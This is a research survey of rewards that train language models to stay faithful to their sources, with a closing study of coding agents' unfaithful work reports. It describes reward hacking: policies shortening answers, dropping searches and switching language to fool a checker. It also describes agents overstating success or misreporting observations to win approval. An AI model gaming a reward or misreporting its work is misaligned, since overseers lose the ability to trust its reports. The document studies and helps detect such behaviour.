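ASC's copy test checks for matching words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. The model trained with ASC wrote fewer near-copies than the original model in 17 of the 20 cases, but longer training could change that. The copy test also suits explanations better than work reports. If the test ignores punctuation, both sentences of the plain backup report count as copied and get no reward, because together they repeat six words of the tool result in order.

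ASC's most serious limitation is that it gives no credit for declining a question that the passages don't answer. The trained models answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly refused. On those questions, an AI judge generally preferred the refusal, giving ASC a win rate of only 32.3%.

### Errors the checker misses

No version of this reward can remove an error that its checker accepts. Human raters rejected 39 of 100 summaries from the policy trained by Roit and colleagues. Most of the errors were added names, numbers, places and job titles, and the checker had accepted most of them. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, but the summary called him the Irish Ambassador. The researchers suspect that the checker relied on knowledge from its training instead of the article.

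Rewording the source makes a sentence harder to check. The factuality model of Wu and colleagues classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, and its mistakes were often on sentences that heavily rephrased the passage. The checker of Pham and colleagues accepted 91.4% of the authored sentences closest to the passages' wording and 74.8% of those furthest from it. Some of this gap reflects real errors, because human annotators also find fewer errors in text that copies more. But if checkers also reject some faithful paraphrases, the reward will favour the source's wording even among authored sentences.

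These rewards can also miss small exaggerations. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave models reference material and found that they often overstated it. For example, "many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "no". When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, it found added claims of this and other kinds in 2% of the parts that a model should have answered, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% of the same parts. Mohammadi's own labels often disagreed with both judges. This was a pilot by one researcher, but it suggests that a reward could depend heavily on which model does the checking.

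A checker can also fail because the software gives it too little text to read. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) trained a medical agent with several checkers, which labelled each claim as supported, contradicted or neutral. A neutral label neither raised nor lowered the reward, so one checker that labelled more than 97% of claims neutral provided almost no training signal. Much of the problem was that the software cut the retrieved passages to one or two sentences. When the researchers tripled the length limit, the share of claims the checker labelled supported rose from 0% to 35.7%.

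GPT-4o-mini gave a much stronger signal, which the agent exploited in three ways. Its average answer shrank from 394 to 130 characters, because fewer claims meant fewer contradictions. A penalty for very short answers raised the average to 216 characters, but the agent then stopped searching for evidence in 98% of cases. A bonus for searching fixed that but made the answers shorter again. When the researchers then limited the number of searches and checks, the agent switched to Chinese, which the checker's English-only prompt could not handle properly. An instruction to answer in English stopped this.

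Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate signal trains better answers than a strong one, but the evidence for this is weak. On a measure of similarity to doctors' answers, the policy trained with a moderate checker scored 0.600 and the one trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 0.591, with one training run each. The policy whose checker labelled nearly everything neutral scored 0.599, up from 0.538 before training, so most of the improvement evidently didn't depend on the checker's verdicts. The sequence of shortcuts is more convincing, because each fix obviously changed the policy's behaviour.

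### Omissions and sources that lack the answer

Even a perfect checker wouldn't stop a policy from leaving things out. Suppose the reward is the fraction of claims that are supported, and a policy writes ten claims with an average 90% chance of being supported. If one important claim has only an 80% chance, deleting it raises the expected reward from 0.90 to about 0.91. In general, a policy raises its expected reward by cutting any claim that is less likely to be supported than its average claim, even if the user needs it.

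Faithfulness scores can also mislead when there is no source to check against. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared ways of finding medical documents for GPT-4o-mini to use in its answers. The faithfulness score was 0.89 to 0.90 with retrieved documents and 0.978 with none, because the metric penalised answers that contradicted the documents, and without documents there was nothing to contradict. The score for relevance to the question fell from about 0.7 to 0.29 without documents, so some of these answers may have been honest refusals, but confident answers from memory would have scored just as high on faithfulness.

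If a developer trained an agent with a reward that only penalises contradictions, the agent could make unsupported claims after a failed tool call without being penalised. For example, "Every file now has a safe copy" doesn't contradict an empty tool result. A reward that requires positive support for each claim would reject this sentence, which is a good reason to prefer that kind of reward.

Requiring support creates the opposite problem when the model should withhold an answer. Mohammadi studied this with three-part questions for which the reference material often covered only one or two parts. For example, a user asks whether they must pay a health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free and whether the payment covers their family. If the material covers only the first part, a good response answers it and says the material doesn't settle the rest.

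When Mohammadi scored 20 responses with RAGAS, a widely used metric that measures the share of supported statements, all scored below 1, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. The metric counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement because the reference material didn't say it.

Under such a reward, a response that answers the first part and honestly declines the second scores 1/2. Deleting the honest sentence raises the reward to 1 but leaves the user to notice that part of the question went unanswered. The checker used by Pham and colleagues made the opposite mistake and accepted refusals to questions that the passages did answer. Neither checker tested whether the source covered the question, which determines whether declining to answer is right.

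A reward for these cases would have to score each part of the question separately. It would give credit only for answering covered parts from the source and declining to answer uncovered parts. Mohammadi's evaluation works this way, but the person who wrote the source material also labeled which parts it covered. A developer would have to produce similar labels for thousands of training questions or rely on another model to judge coverage.

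It may not be hard to get models to withhold answers the source doesn't support. Without special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did so for 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to answer only from the material, and to say when it didn't cover something, cut these rates to 0% and 6%. A reward that penalises withholding could therefore train away behaviour that a prompt already produces.

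### Adding coverage and overall quality

Most developers try to close these gaps by adding further terms to the reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, measured what each addition does. They checked claims against web searches instead of a supplied source, so their experiments concern factuality, but the reward has the same form. If an answer makes $T$ claims, of which $F$ are supported, the reward is

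$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, J.$$

The first term is close to the supported share. The second rewards detail, but each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. In the third, $J$ is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with different weights on the three terms. For the last column, GPT-4o compared the answers with those of the original model.

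| Terms in the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Support and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
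| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding support alone didn't make these answers less detailed, perhaps because of the extra 1 in the denominator. An answer with a single supported claim earns 1/2, while one with 30 earns 30/31, so the first term already rewards some detail.

Adding the detail term improved both measures of factuality but made the answers worse overall. The policy had learned to add general statements that were true but barely relevant. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A policy can increase the number of supported claims in an answer without covering what the user asked about.

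The quality term raised the win rate above 50% and reduced factuality only slightly compared with rewarding support alone. This was the best trade-off in the experiment for a user who wants short, relevant answers. But winning the judge's comparison added 0.1 points to the reward, about as much as three supported claims in an answer with 30. A policy could therefore include about three unsupported claims without lowering its reward if they made the answer appealing enough to win. The results show that the policy didn't do this on a large scale, though Chen and colleagues had no human ratings to confirm the answers' factuality or quality.

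Ji and colleagues multiplied a correctness score by a factor that depended on the checker's verdicts, instead of adding the terms. Faithful but wrong answers then get low rewards, and so do correct answers full of contradicted claims. This removes one kind of trade-off, but it didn't prevent the very short answers.

A quality term can also bring back the original problem. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a general preference reward model to its factuality reward to keep answers readable and appealing. In the backup example, suppose such a model scores the polished report 2 points above the plain one, whatever the tool returned. The checker's reward is 2/3 of a point higher for the plain report, so the plain report gets the higher total reward only if the preference score has a weight below 1/3.

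Even if the preference model has a low weight, the policy can still leave out the 37 failed files and write "Good news! The backup completed successfully." The claim check penalizes false claims but not omissions, so this report passes as well as the plain one does. If the preference model scores it higher for being friendlier, any positive weight is enough to make it win. To prevent this, the reward needs a coverage term that checks for the number of failed files, so someone has to decide in advance which facts in the source a user must be told.

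## Rewards that pay for dependence on the input

Another family of source-aware rewards measures whether the output would have been different, or less likely, with another source or with none. These rewards use the difference between a sentence like "The backup completed successfully", which an agent could write after almost any backup, and one like "37 files failed", which fits only a few.

Rewarding dependence on the input doesn't require a list of the facts that a user must be told. Its weakness is that a policy can use the input and still be inaccurate, for example by misreading the tool result and wrongly reporting 73 failed files.

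### Training on mismatched prompts

The simplest design changes the reward model's training data. Ordinary preference pairs contain two responses to the same prompt, so a reward model can usually rank them without using the prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, point out that if 80% of winning responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens.

They add two kinds of pairs to the data. One kind compares a response to the prompt with a response to another prompt, and the on-topic response always wins, even if raters originally rejected it. The other kind contains two responses to other prompts and is labeled a tie.

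The ties act directly on the prompt-free gap. Suppose the two backup reports appear under a question about pasta. If the reward model prefers the polished one with probability $P$, the usual loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log P - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-P).$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when $P$ is one half. A two-point lead for the polished report raises it to 1.13, so training pushes the lead towards zero.

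However, a reward model can fit both kinds of pairs by checking the topic first. It can score two off-topic responses equally and still score the polished report higher whenever the request is about backups.

Liu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 700,000 ordinary pairs, then retrained it with about 1.7 million added pairs that the first version had judged poorly. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, with a gain from 51.5% to 65.6% on hard chat pairs and a drop from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. For policies trained with DPO, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%.

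Much of that last gain may come from length, since ODIN, a method that removes only the preference for length, reached 48.3%. Leaving out the ties lowered the win rate by less than a point, so the pairs aimed most directly at the prompt-free gap contributed little.

A developer could make the mismatches harder by taking them from other runs of the same backup tool. "412 GB saved. 37 files failed" would then lose when paired with the tool result of a different run. But if 95% of backups have no failed files, two random runs will both have no failures about 90% of the time, and a report that every file has a safe copy would be right for both. Labelling that report wrong for either run would teach the reward model to reject a true report, so someone would have to check which reports conflict with the new source.

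Other methods try to remove the reward for polish rather than add one for using the prompt, so the resulting score could still be unaffected by the tool result. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) generates training pairs that separate the attributes that should determine a reward from those that merely accompany it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* splits the reward model's internal representation in a similar way and bases the score on only one part.

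### Reconstructing the prompt from the response

If a response addresses a request, it should be possible to work out from the response roughly what the user asked. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, turn this idea into a training signal called CARP. A small decoder takes features $u(y)$ of the response and predicts the vector $e(x)$ that a language model uses to represent the prompt. The score is the squared error,

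$$s(x,y) = \lVert L\,u(y) + b - e(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $L$ and $b$ are the decoder's weights. The training data contain four responses to each of 20,000 prompts. The decoder can therefore learn from what the four have in common, while differences in style tend to cancel out.

The error then enters the Bradley–Terry loss with a weight $k$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) + k\,[s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)]\big).$$

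The best-fitting reward is the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the error. For example, if the chosen response's ordinary reward is 1 point higher than the rejected response's, and $k$ times its error is 0.5 lower, the new gap is 1.5 points.

Lu and colleagues compared CARP with an adapted version of RRM. The table gives RewardBench accuracies for three reward models, all with 9 billion parameters and trained on the same 70,000 preference pairs.

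| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 96.4% | 63.4% | 89.7% | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| RRM | 97.2% | 68.0% | 81.0% | 91.4% | 85.9% |
| CARP | 94.7% | 68.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% |

Both methods beat ordinary training, but CARP's lead over RRM is small, and the table shows CARP at its best value of $k$. With a 2-billion-parameter model, RRM scored higher, 75.5% to 74.5%. When the 9-billion-parameter model picked the best of eight responses, CARP raised the length-adjusted win rate from 48.3% to 49.9% and left the ordinary win rate unchanged.

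The decoder preferred a response over a longer or more flattering rewrite of the same content 87.7% of the time, but it preferred responses that people had chosen over ones they had rejected only 48.7% of the time. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the error adds something that human labels don't contain, though they acknowledge that it may favour a response that is on topic but factually wrong. A less generous reading is that the error detects padding but is almost no help in judging which of two real answers is better.

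Refusals are another difficulty, because a good refusal may contain little of what the user asked for. Lu and colleagues turned the term off for the most extreme 7% of training pairs, but safety accuracy still fell slightly. An agent that honestly reports that a tool returned nothing usable might lose reward for the same reason.

Reconstruction can in principle penalise omissions, as back-translation does, because a reader can recover the number 37 from the plain backup report but not from "The backup completed successfully." CARP is probably too coarse to do this reliably, since it represents the whole prompt as a single vector. A finer version would pick up the number but would also reward a policy for copying the tool result.

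### Comparing probabilities with and without the source

A *contrastive likelihood* reward measures how much the source raises the probability of the output. Write $x$ for the request without its source and $s$ for the source:

$$C(y) = \log P(y \mid x, s) - \log P(y \mid x).$$

The table applies this to three outputs after a backup with 37 failed files, using made-up log-probabilities.

| Output | With the tool result | Without it | Reward |
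|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "37 files failed" | −2 | −9 | 7 |
| "Completed successfully" | −3 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| "73 files failed" | −5 | −9 | 4 |

The tool result makes "37 files failed" about 1,100 times as likely, but "completed successfully" only 1.6 times as likely. Phrases that suit any backup, such as "Good news!", add almost nothing to the reward because they are about equally likely with or without the tool result.

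By Bayes' rule, the reward also equals $\log P(s \mid x,y) - \log P(s \mid x)$. The second term is the same for every output, so the reward ranks outputs by how probable they make the true source, which makes contrastive likelihood a form of reconstruction. The equality holds exactly only if the probabilities are consistent with one another, and a language model's probabilities may not be.

This reward can reinforce a misreading of the tool result. "73 files failed" earns 4 points because the tool result makes any mention of dozens of failures more likely. If GRPO compares all three outputs, their advantages are about +1.2, −1.3 and +0.1, so training makes the misreading slightly more likely. If the group contains only the misreading and "completed successfully", the misreading's advantage is +1, and training reinforces it much more strongly.

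Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, used this kind of reward to train policies that answer questions from retrieved documents. Labels identify the documents $D^+$ that support the right answer. The method removes these one at a time from the full set $D$ and uses the removal that lowers the output's probability most:

$$E(y) = \log P(y \mid x, D) - \min_{d \in D^+} \log P(y \mid x, D \setminus \{d\}).$$

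The reward is $E(y)/\sqrt{T}$ for an output of $T$ tokens, or zero if $E(y)$ is below a threshold. Tan and colleagues also tried a combined reward. They rescaled the contrastive reward from 0 to 1 within each group of outputs, then multiplied it by 1 if the output contained the correct answer and by 0 if it didn't. If the correct answer is "37 files failed" and we ignore the length adjustment, the combined rewards for the three backup outputs are 1, 0 and 0.

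The next table gives the accuracy of models with 8 and 30 billion parameters on PRGB, a benchmark that uses placeholders to stop models from answering from memory.

| Training | 8B | 8B with reasoning | 30B | 30B with reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised only | 74.1% | 84.7% | 73.8% | 84.5% |
| Correctness reward | 76.6% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 85.9% |
| Contrastive reward | 76.6% | 88.1% | 78.7% | 89.5% |
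| Combined reward | 77.6% | 89.4% | 79.3% | 88.9% |

Compared with the correctness reward, the contrastive reward gained more than 3 points only for the larger model with reasoning and made no difference for the smaller model without reasoning, although Tan and colleagues report a margin of more than 3 points in every comparison. The combined reward was more consistent, with gains of 1 to 3 points. It also helped on ordinary questions. Averaged over all seven test sets, the 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning scored 85.0% with the combined reward and 83.6% with the correctness reward.

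Multiplying the two rewards worked better than adding them on ordinary questions (83.7% versus 82.7%) but slightly worse on PRGB (79.3% versus 80.0%). A wrong answer that follows the documents closely earns no reward when the two are multiplied, but still earns some reward when they are added.

### How a policy can inflate the contrast

The easiest way for a policy to inflate the reward is to write longer answers, because every token that the source makes more likely adds to the total. Without a correction for length, Tan and colleagues' policy repeated itself until it reached the output limit. Dividing the total by the answer's length $T$ hindered learning, while dividing by $\sqrt{T}$ let answers grow at first and then level off.

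The reward also favors details that are hard to predict, whether or not they matter. Suppose the backup log includes a random eight-character run ID, with 16 possibilities for each character. Without the log, the ID has a log-probability of about −22. With the log, the ID is easy to copy, so including it could add roughly three times as much reward as including "37 files failed". Dividing by $\sqrt{T}$ would reduce this advantage but not necessarily remove it. In an example from Tan and colleagues, the tokens with high rewards include document numbers as well as facts.

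The score without the source can also change. If the score for "completed successfully" without the tool result dropped from −3.5 to −8, its reward would rise from 0.5 to 5 although the report hadn't changed. Tan and colleagues found that their policy's answers became steadily less likely without the key document, while their likelihood with it levelled off. They interpret this as growing reliance on the documents. Accuracy without documents stayed about the same during training, which supports their interpretation. The final policy answered 83.8% of questions correctly with documents and 27.9% without, compared with 72.0% and 29.1% for a released model of the same size.

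GRPO also limits the danger. It uses the reward only to decide which outputs to reinforce, so it doesn't directly lower the probability the model gives an output when the source is missing.

In *SignRAG*, Rao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) guard against this change by using a frozen copy of the model to compute the score without the source. Their policy translates sign-language videos using retrieved translations of similar videos, and the reward measures how much those translations raise the output's probability.

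The frozen copy leaves a different problem, because the current policy still computes the score with the tool result. If training makes the policy more confident in "completed successfully" in general, that score could rise from −3 to −1. The reward would then rise from 0.5 to 2.5, even if the policy used the tool result no more than before. Using the frozen model for both scores would fix this, since the policy could then raise the reward only by writing something different.

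On Chinese sign language, BLEU-4, a word-overlap score, was 31.2 before reinforcement learning. It rose to 32.0 with a reward for similarity to a human translation, 31.7 with the contrastive reward and 32.9 with both. This is the closest any of these methods comes to a test on translation, but the source is the video, which the model receives in both conditions. The contrastive reward favors using the retrieved examples and could encourage a policy to copy a phrase from them that the signer never used.

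### Preference training that neglects the picture

Some of the clearest evidence that models neglect a source comes from those that answer questions about images. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. The two versions scored about the same on MMHalBench, a benchmark that checks answers for hallucinations, so preference training had evidently gained little from the images.

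Their remedy is a conditional preference, which keeps the answer fixed and changes the image. Write $m$ for the original image, $m'$ for a version with less information and $\rho(y \mid m)$ for the probability ratio in the DPO loss, given image $m$. The extra loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_c \mid m) - \log \rho(y_c \mid m')]\big).$$

The loss falls when the original image increases the probability of the chosen answer more than it did under the reference model. The $\beta \log Z$ terms that cancel in ordinary DPO don't cancel here, because the images differ, but the loss still omits them. Another loss penalises the policy for making the chosen answer less likely than it was under the reference model.

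The table's first two columns give the share of answers that contain a hallucination on each of two benchmarks. The last column gives the share of an image's objects that the model mentions on a third benchmark.

| Model and training | MMHalBench | Object HalBench | Objects mentioned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bunny 3B, before | 58% | 43.0% | 75.6% |
| Bunny 3B, DPO | 56% | 44.3% | 74.1% |
| Bunny 3B, mDPO | 42% | 27.0% | 67.4% |
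| LLaVA 7B, before | 57% | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA 7B, DPO | 65% | 49.0% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA 7B, mDPO | 54% | 35.7% | 52.4% |

The new training reduced hallucinations in both models, and experts rated the smaller model's answers at least as good as those from DPO 89% of the time. Some of the improvement may be due to both models' answers mentioning fewer objects than after DPO.

The smaller model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 27.0% when the second image $m'$ was a small crop of the original. It rose to 40.7%, not far below the rate with ordinary DPO, when $m'$ was an unrelated image. A random image is too easy to reject, and the same is probably true of a random prompt in RRM.

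Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning on maths and reasoning problems with pictures. Of 200 errors they examined from a policy trained with GRPO, 67% came from misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, masks about 60% of the image $I$ to make $I'$ and adds a bonus for outputs whose probabilities change:

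$$\gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, I)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, I')\big).$$

Average accuracy rose from 47.9% to 49.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 58.8% to 61.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Errors in reading the image fell by 30.5%. The paper's largest gain, 17.5% in relative terms, is less informative because the baseline collapsed late in training.

The bonus has no upper limit, and it measures only whether the probabilities change, not whether the image supports the output. When $\gamma$ was too large, the policy wrote words unrelated to the problem, and the smaller model's average accuracy fell to 34.4%. The larger model collapsed at a lower value of $\gamma$. Penalising randomness in the outputs for both the full and the masked image prevented collapse at moderate values of $\gamma$, but not at the highest one. Masking the entire image also made collapse more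 likely. Unlike CTRL-RAG, PAPO directly changes the policy's probabilities to increase the contrast, so the policy can increase its bonus by assigning unusual probabilities when the image is masked.

### Choosing between two nearly identical sources

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, came closest to testing this kind of training on tool results. Their method, ContextRL, shows the model a question, an answer and two similar contexts, and trains it to pick the context that supports the answer. If $\Delta$ is the model's score for the right choice minus its score for the wrong one, the loss is

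$$-\log \sigma\big(\text{clip}(\Delta, -c, c)\big),$$

where the limit $c$ keeps very confident choices from dominating. For the backup example, the model would see "37 files failed" and two logs that differ only in that number. A model that ignored the logs would be right half the time.

The contexts for coding agents were records of their work, including tool outputs. The two records in each pair concerned the same function in the same version of a program but addressed different problems. The researchers hid the edits that would have revealed the answer. Filtering 66,000 records left only 1,000 pairs. In a preliminary test, open models with 8 and 9 billion parameters did little better than guessing, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 40 points higher.

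Training on these pairs alongside GRPO beat GRPO alone by an average of 2.2 points on five benchmarks. A specialised coding model solved 30.2% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 28.0%. Treating the same pairs as ordinary training examples helped little or did harm, so the choice between contexts seems to matter, not just the extra data. On 12 image benchmarks, ContextRL averaged 53.4% and PAPO averaged 52.2%.

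A policy can't raise this score by padding its reports, because the selection task is separate from writing them. For the same reason, the training may not make the reports more accurate. A model could learn to match "37 files failed" to the right log and still write "completed successfully" in its report to a user. The coding benchmarks measured whether the programs worked but not how accurately the agent described its work. None of the studies in this section tested document summaries, translations of written text or reports of tool results.

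### Adding correctness and support

Experiments with methods that force models to follow a supplied text show what can go wrong when a model relies more on the text without reading it any better. In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used questions where the text contradicts what the model remembers. They counted errors where the model stuck to its memory and errors where it used the text but took the wrong information from it. The methods in the table change the prompt or how the model picks each word, without training the model.

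| Method | Memory errors, MuSiQue | Text errors, MuSiQue | Memory errors, SQuAD | Text errors, SQuAD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 13.6% | 5.2% | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| Prompting | 9.0% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 14.1% |
| Changed word choice | 7.3% | 14.3% | 9.0% | 16.4% |

Changing the word choice nearly halved memory errors, but the total error rate rose on both sets of questions, from 18.8% to 21.6% on one and from 23.5% to 25.4% on the other. A reward for dependence alone could have the same effect, because it scores "73 files failed" higher than a report that ignores the log.

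When the right answer is known, a correctness reward avoids rewarding misreadings, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning follows the source. In *GRACE* (2026), training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on correctness alone improved its answers but lowered one judge's faithfulness score for its reasoning steps from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps reversed the decline and improved the answers further. A work report often has no single right answer, so a developer would probably need the claim check as well.

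The correctness term must also allow for sources that don't contain the answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with one text that is sufficient to answer it and one that isn't. The reward favours answering with the first text and abstaining with the second. A policy that always declared failure would lose on half of these cases, which addresses the gap in the experiments with broken tools. However, with a sufficient text, even a wrong answer earns more than abstaining. A policy trained this way on bank records would earn more by misreporting a balance than by admitting that it couldn't read the record. The researchers also tested a version that penalises wrong answers and abstentions equally when the text is sufficient.

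An agent that chooses its own sources can undermine any of these rewards. For example, a backup agent could query a tool that lists only successful copies and then report that list faithfully. *MedAgent-R1* calls this dual control, because its medical agent chose both what to search for and how to use the results. That agent's reward has a separate term for whether each search returned relevant evidence, and it gives credit for a correct answer only if every claim meets a minimum level of support. A relevance term may not be enough for the backup agent, because a list of successful copies is relevant to a question about a backup.

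### When the source is wrong

Rewarding dependence on the input makes a policy more likely to repeat its source's mistakes. Users usually want this in a translation or a summary, but it can be harmful when an agent answers questions or reports on its work, as with the formatter that described a partial search as a full one.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise a correct answer that contradicts a mistaken document. The combined reward doesn't solve this, because it gives zero both to an answer that repeats the document's mistake, which is wrong, and to a correct answer from memory, which the document made less likely. If every output in the group is one of these two kinds, GRPO gets no training signal.

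Zhang and colleagues propose having the model write down what it learned in training, compare this with the supplied text and reason about any conflict before answering. This raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on the MuSiQue questions from 67.8% to 79.9%. But the correct answers to those questions follow the supplied text, so the result doesn't show that the model would recognise a wrong text.

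An agent can often compare two sources. Suppose the backup tool reports "0 files failed" but its log contains 37 copy errors. The agent would be most useful if it reported both and noted that they conflict. A contrastive reward could encourage this if it treated both the status line and the log as supporting documents, because removing either would make the agent's report much less likely. But the reward could reinforce such a report only after the policy had written one.

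## Supervising agents through their reports

When an agent backs up a drive, it sees what the backup tool returned, but the person who asked for the backup often sees only the agent's report. Delegating would save little time if the supervisor had to read every command and its output. But relying on the report means judging the work by the agent's own account of it.

Suppose a supervisor approves 90% of reports that claim success and 20% of those that admit failure. An agent that completes half its tasks and reports honestly gets approval 55% of the time. If it learns to complete 60% of its tasks, approval rises to 62%. If it instead learns to claim success every time, approval rises to 90%, though it still completes only half its tasks. Training on approval can therefore make the reports more persuasive much faster than it improves the work. Wen and colleagues found that approval rose faster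 than accuracy even when evaluators had the source but little time, and a supervisor who has only the report can check even less.

### False claims in coding agents' reports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied how often this kind of supervision goes wrong in real software work, using SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. To find clear cases, they started with 1,221 problems that an earlier study had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting and kept those in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They compared each claim with the record of the agent's commands, edits and tool results, and classified 339 claims from 258 cases.

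| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | "Done", after the agent pushed its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | A count of 14 pending to-do items, when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | A definite cause for silent audio, when no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | A new version "deployed and healthy", based on a health check of the old one |

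The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

Overstated success took three main forms. In 110 claims, the agent had left out a required part of the work. In 71, its change failed under a condition that the agent had promised in its report to cover. For example, one agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again, but the search page still requested 100. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. For example, a plugin passed a 19-millisecond startup test with a stand-in for the real program. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the next attempt.

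Most of these agents had done real work. The one that reported "Done" had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed a branch, but the pull request the user cared about tracked a branch somewhere else. The case of the polished backup report is similar, since the tool did save 412 GB. A supervisor looking for signs of activity will find plenty in both cases.

### How the researchers chose and labelled the cases

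The 69.3% figure describes errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Users soon find out when a feature doesn't work, but they may never question a wrong count or a plausible explanation of a bug. Overstated success therefore probably makes up a smaller share of all false claims than of these. The researchers also left 56 claims unclassified because they couldn't tell from the records what had happened, so the results favour well-documented problems.

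Another drawback of requiring an admission is that an agent may give in to a user who is wrong, but the comparison with the records protects against this. Two authors coded the claims independently, with good agreement (average Cohen's kappa was 0.757 across the eleven subtypes, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

To measure how common false claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and took one report from each where possible. They removed reports that were out of scope or unclear, which left 435. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim: 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

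This is the better figure for a supervisor, because reports entered the sample whether or not anyone had complained about them. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 33% to 42%. The labelling was less rigorous than for the first set, since one author annotated the reports and another checked those annotations instead of labelling the reports independently. Claims that the researchers couldn't resolve or didn't extract count as accurate, so the true share may be higher. The sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs from public repositories, and company software teams may see a different rate.

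The 37.24% also includes both serious and minor errors. A wrong to-do count does little harm, but a developer who wrongly believes a fix is running in production may stop looking for the fault.

### What false claims cost users

In the 286 cases where the researchers could trace what followed the challenge, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median three) and 12.71 minutes of agent responses and tool calls (median 5.57). These times exclude the gaps before a user's next message, so they don't measure the user's own work. They include repairs, such as pushing the changes to the right repository, that would have been needed even if the agent had reported honestly.

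Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. The share was still 30.71% after the researchers removed the messages that first raised the problem. Broken software annoys people even when an agent describes it honestly, so the false claims explain only part of the difference. But these figures don't account for users who believed a false report and never found out.

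### Checking a report against the record

Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the complete report and the record of the work before it, but nothing from afterwards. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the record and returns a verdict with the evidence and a reason. The four categories guide what it looks for, such as whether a passing test covered the version the agent named.

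The baseline gave the same model the same records and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims in the report. The researchers compared the two methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---:|---:|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Share of unfaithful claims it flagged | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of its flags that were right | 90.93% | 78.75% |

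F1 combines the last two measures into one score, and macro-F1 averages that score over the faithful and unfaithful claims. The gap of about 13 points has a 95% interval of 9.7 to 15.5. The published rates imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed roughly 60 of them and raised about 40 false alarms, while the baseline missed about 195 and raised about 80 false alarms.

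Even with the whole record, a strong model missed two fifths of the false claims when the request was casual. One agent reported a list with "infinite scroll" although the page had a "Load more" button, and only FaithDetector detected the error. The categories and the instruction to go through every claim may each have contributed to its advantage, but the experiment didn't test them separately. The researchers also acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would make its score too high.

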